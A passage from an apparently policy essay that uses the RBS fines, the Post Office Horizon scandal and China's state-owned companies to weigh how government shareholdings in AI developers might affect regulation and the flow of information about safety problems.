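Ownership does not seem to have protected RBS from its regulator. In November 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority fined five banks for failing to control traders who tried to manipulate currency markets. RBS, still about 80% state-owned, paid £217 million, almost the same as the £216 million paid by HSBC, which had taken no government capital. The case is only weak evidence of the regulator's independence, because the Treasury receives fines, minus enforcement costs. The state lost about £174 million through its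 shares but collected most of the £217 million, so the fine cost it little or nothing.

### The government's director at the Post Office

The Post Office scandal shows how a government can own a whole company, have a director on its board and still fail to learn that the company is doing serious harm. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, sometimes showed false shortfalls in branch accounts. Over 15 years, courts convicted more than 700 subpostmasters, who ran local branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting, according to Civil Service World's *Post Office scandal*. The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself. No regulator had the job of checking Horizon, so the government, as shareholder, was one of the few outsiders able to question it.

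The Shareholder Executive put its first director on the Post Office board in 2012. Richard Callard, who held the seat from March 2014 to March 2018, also led the team of officials that advised ministers on the company. He told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that his confidentiality agreement let him share board papers with his team and others in government. He passed on what he judged relevant. He had never been a non-executive director before, and he was supposed to spend half his time on a state-owned investment bank.

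He never received much of the most important evidence. In its closing submissions to the inquiry, UK Government Investments (2024) described what the board and officials had received.

| Date | Information inside the Post Office | What reached the government |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | A lawyer, Simon Clarke, raises doubts about the credibility of the main expert witness in its prosecutions | Nothing; the board did not see the advice either |
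| April–June 2014 | The accounting firm Deloitte refers to possible remote access to Horizon | The board, including Callard, receives the findings by email |
| February 2016 | Jonathan Swift, a senior barrister, raises concerns about Horizon and past prosecutions | The chairman sends the minister a reassuring letter instead of the report |
| From April 2016 | Lawyers advise on a lawsuit by subpostmasters | Officials get an agreement on access to the advice in June 2018 |

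The Deloitte findings did reach the government's director. They mattered because, if someone elsewhere could change a branch's accounts, the subpostmaster might not be to blame for a shortfall. UK Government Investments now says the board's failure to order a wider investigation was a significant missed opportunity.

Callard told the inquiry that he was "not curious enough". By early 2015 he had concluded that investigators would find no fault in Horizon that explained the losses. He had some reason to think so, since two and a half years of investigation had not persuaded the board that such a fault existed, and the Post Office answered each new criticism with a long, detailed rebuttal. But he relied heavily on summaries by the Post Office, the company under investigation. When counsel asked how he had checked its claims, he said he mostly asked follow-up questions.

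Officials were also close to the company. In December 2014 Callard sent the Post Office a minister's draft speech and asked its staff to look for "things we shouldn't say". He explained that officials routinely checked facts with the company before debates in Parliament. In August 2015 an official in the Shareholder Executive arranged to tell the Post Office, before a meeting, about the "mood and position" of Lucy Neville-Rolfe, the minister responsible for it.

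Neville-Rolfe had doubts about Horizon, but officials repeatedly told her that it was a matter for the Post Office. Civil Service World reports that she suspected they may have believed dogmatically that such companies should be free from government interference. In oral evidence to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, she agreed that officials had aligned themselves very closely with the company. UK Government Investments has apologised for being too trusting, but says there is no evidence that any of its staff knew of defects or wrongful convictions and hid them.

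Tom Cooper, who succeeded Callard in 2018, had better access to documents, and he came to doubt the Post Office's legal case once he could read its lawyers' advice. He pressed managers to plan for defeat, with little success, and the company lost a crucial ruling in March 2019. In November 2018 he had also asked whether the lawsuit could affect past convictions. According to UK Government Investments, nobody seems to have raised this before.

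In 2018 the business department began setting up its own postal policy team, so that the officials who managed the shares no longer handled policy as well. Since 2020 the minister has also had a formal power to give the board directions. UK Government Investments argues that ministers now have all the powers they need, but the power to give directions is useful only if the minister knows that something is wrong.

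The inquiry has not yet published its findings on who was responsible. Its chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, said in July that the remaining five volumes were still some months from being ready (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). He had already concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, The Independent reported. The company therefore had the information needed by the government's director, who sat on its board and owed it a legal duty.

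With only a minority stake in an AI developer, a government would also have less power to replace managers who kept its director uninformed.

### Chinese companies that outrank their regulators

SASAC, which oversees 100 non-financial companies for China's central government, makes little attempt to keep politics out of them. Leutert and Zhu (2026) explain in *Red and Green?* that the Communist Party's Organization Department and higher Party bodies control leadership appointments at the most important companies, while SASAC controls them at the rest. The companies' own boards cannot choose or assess senior managers or set their pay. SASAC grades those managers every year from A to E on financial results, and also judges how well companies in strategic industries serve national goals.

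The heads of China's state-owned companies hold ranks equivalent to those of government officials, which affects whether a regulator can give them orders. *Central Protectionism in China* (Eaton and Kostka, 2017) reports that 54 of about 120 company heads held full ministerial rank in 2010. Leutert and Zhu put the heads of the most important companies one grade lower, with a few exceptions. Even at the lower grade, they would far outrank the local officials who inspect their plants. Hove (2026) ranks the electricity company State Grid above the National Energy Administration, which makes much of China's energy policy. The two would be roughly equal on Leutert and Zhu's account.

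Eaton and Kostka collected 2,370 reports of environmental violations by these companies between 2004 and 2016. Six electricity and oil companies accounted for 62% of them. Most of the reports came from local environmental authorities, so regulators often knew about the pollution but struggled to make the companies stop.

The steelmaker Anshan Iron and Steel ignored an order from a provincial regulator to halt production. A subsidiary of PetroChina refused to pay 110 million yuan in pollution fees and 850 million yuan in compensation, even after a vice-governor stepped in. It returned to negotiations only when a court froze 22 of its bank accounts in 2013. That year the city of Anqing fined the oil company Sinopec 90,000 yuan, a trivial sum for a company its size, and Sinopec paid. Eaton and Kostka think the city collected the fine only because a former vice-mayor ran its environmental bureau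 and had support from Beijing.

Officials in one district of Shanxi province wanted two state-owned power companies to save energy. They appealed to the city, the province and finally State Grid's headquarters, without success. They also worried that the companies would cut off the district's electricity if pushed too hard.

The database covers no private companies, so these cases do not prove that state companies pollute more than private ones. Earlier researchers attributed much of China's industrial pollution to small private factories and former village enterprises. The biggest state companies run many of the country's largest power stations and refineries, so a high number of violations is unsurprising.

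Comparing levels of government gives better evidence about ownership. A province receives the profits of the companies it owns, while profits from SASAC's companies go to Beijing. Dialogue Earth argues that provinces therefore favour their own companies over central ones in the electricity market, and that local companies may also face looser oversight. If so, provincial officials are most lenient when their own government owns the company, as critics of AI stakes would predict. But provinces could also be lenient because they want the jobs and growth that local companies bring. The argument also relies more on provinces' incentives than on a count of penalties.

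The central government has tried to overcome the problem of rank. The environment ministry stopped approving new projects by PetroChina and Sinopec in August 2013 because they had missed pollution targets, and a law in force since 2015 allows daily fines without the earlier cap. In 2019 inspection teams led by officials of ministerial rank began examining some of SASAC's companies directly. These measures strengthen the regulator but do not move the companies further from politicians.

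### Distance and information

SASAC is the weakest barrier against political help for a company, because the Party that controls the government also chooses the people who run its most important companies. Temasek is a stronger barrier, at least formally, because its constitutional safeguards make it hard to move money secretly to a favoured company, though a minister could still help one by speaking to a regulator. Britain's arrangement for holding its bank shares was in between, since ministers intervened repeatedly but mostly in public.

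Whether officials learned of problems and could act on them varied by country. Chinese regulators knew about problems but often could not act on them. Singapore's bank regulator could act, and did not need Temasek to tell it that customers were locked out of their accounts. At Britain's Post Office, managers and lawyers kept the most serious problems to themselves, and officials discounted what subpostmasters told them.

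A passive fund for AI shares would follow Temasek's approach and go further, appointing no directors or only independent ones. Its managers would have little inside information to use against a safety regulator, but they would also be unable to warn anyone about a dangerous model. Sanders wants public directors partly because they could learn of such dangers. Removing confidentiality rules would not be enough to make this work, because the Post Office's director was already free to tell ministers what he learned. He also needed the original documents, more time, and advisers who did not depend on the company.

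The officials who oversaw the Post Office were too close to the company. They urged the minister to stay out of its business while they shared drafts of her predecessor's speech with its staff. A fund manager could make the same mistake with an AI developer by treating a safety complaint as political interference and the developer's reply as expert advice. The manager could do this without any pressure from a minister, and might sincerely believe that it protected the company's independence.

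Regulators can avoid some of the trade-off by getting information directly from companies rather than through the shareholder. China requires about 15,000 factories, many of them state-owned, to report their emissions in real time, and anyone can see the figures online. Governments could similarly require AI developers to send records of serious incidents straight to the agency that reviews their models, and give the developers' staff a legal right to contact it. The fund could then keep its distance from the company without leaving the regulator uninformed. But unlike factory sensors, which measure known pollutants, an AI developer's staff would first have to recognise that a model's odd behaviour was worth reporting.
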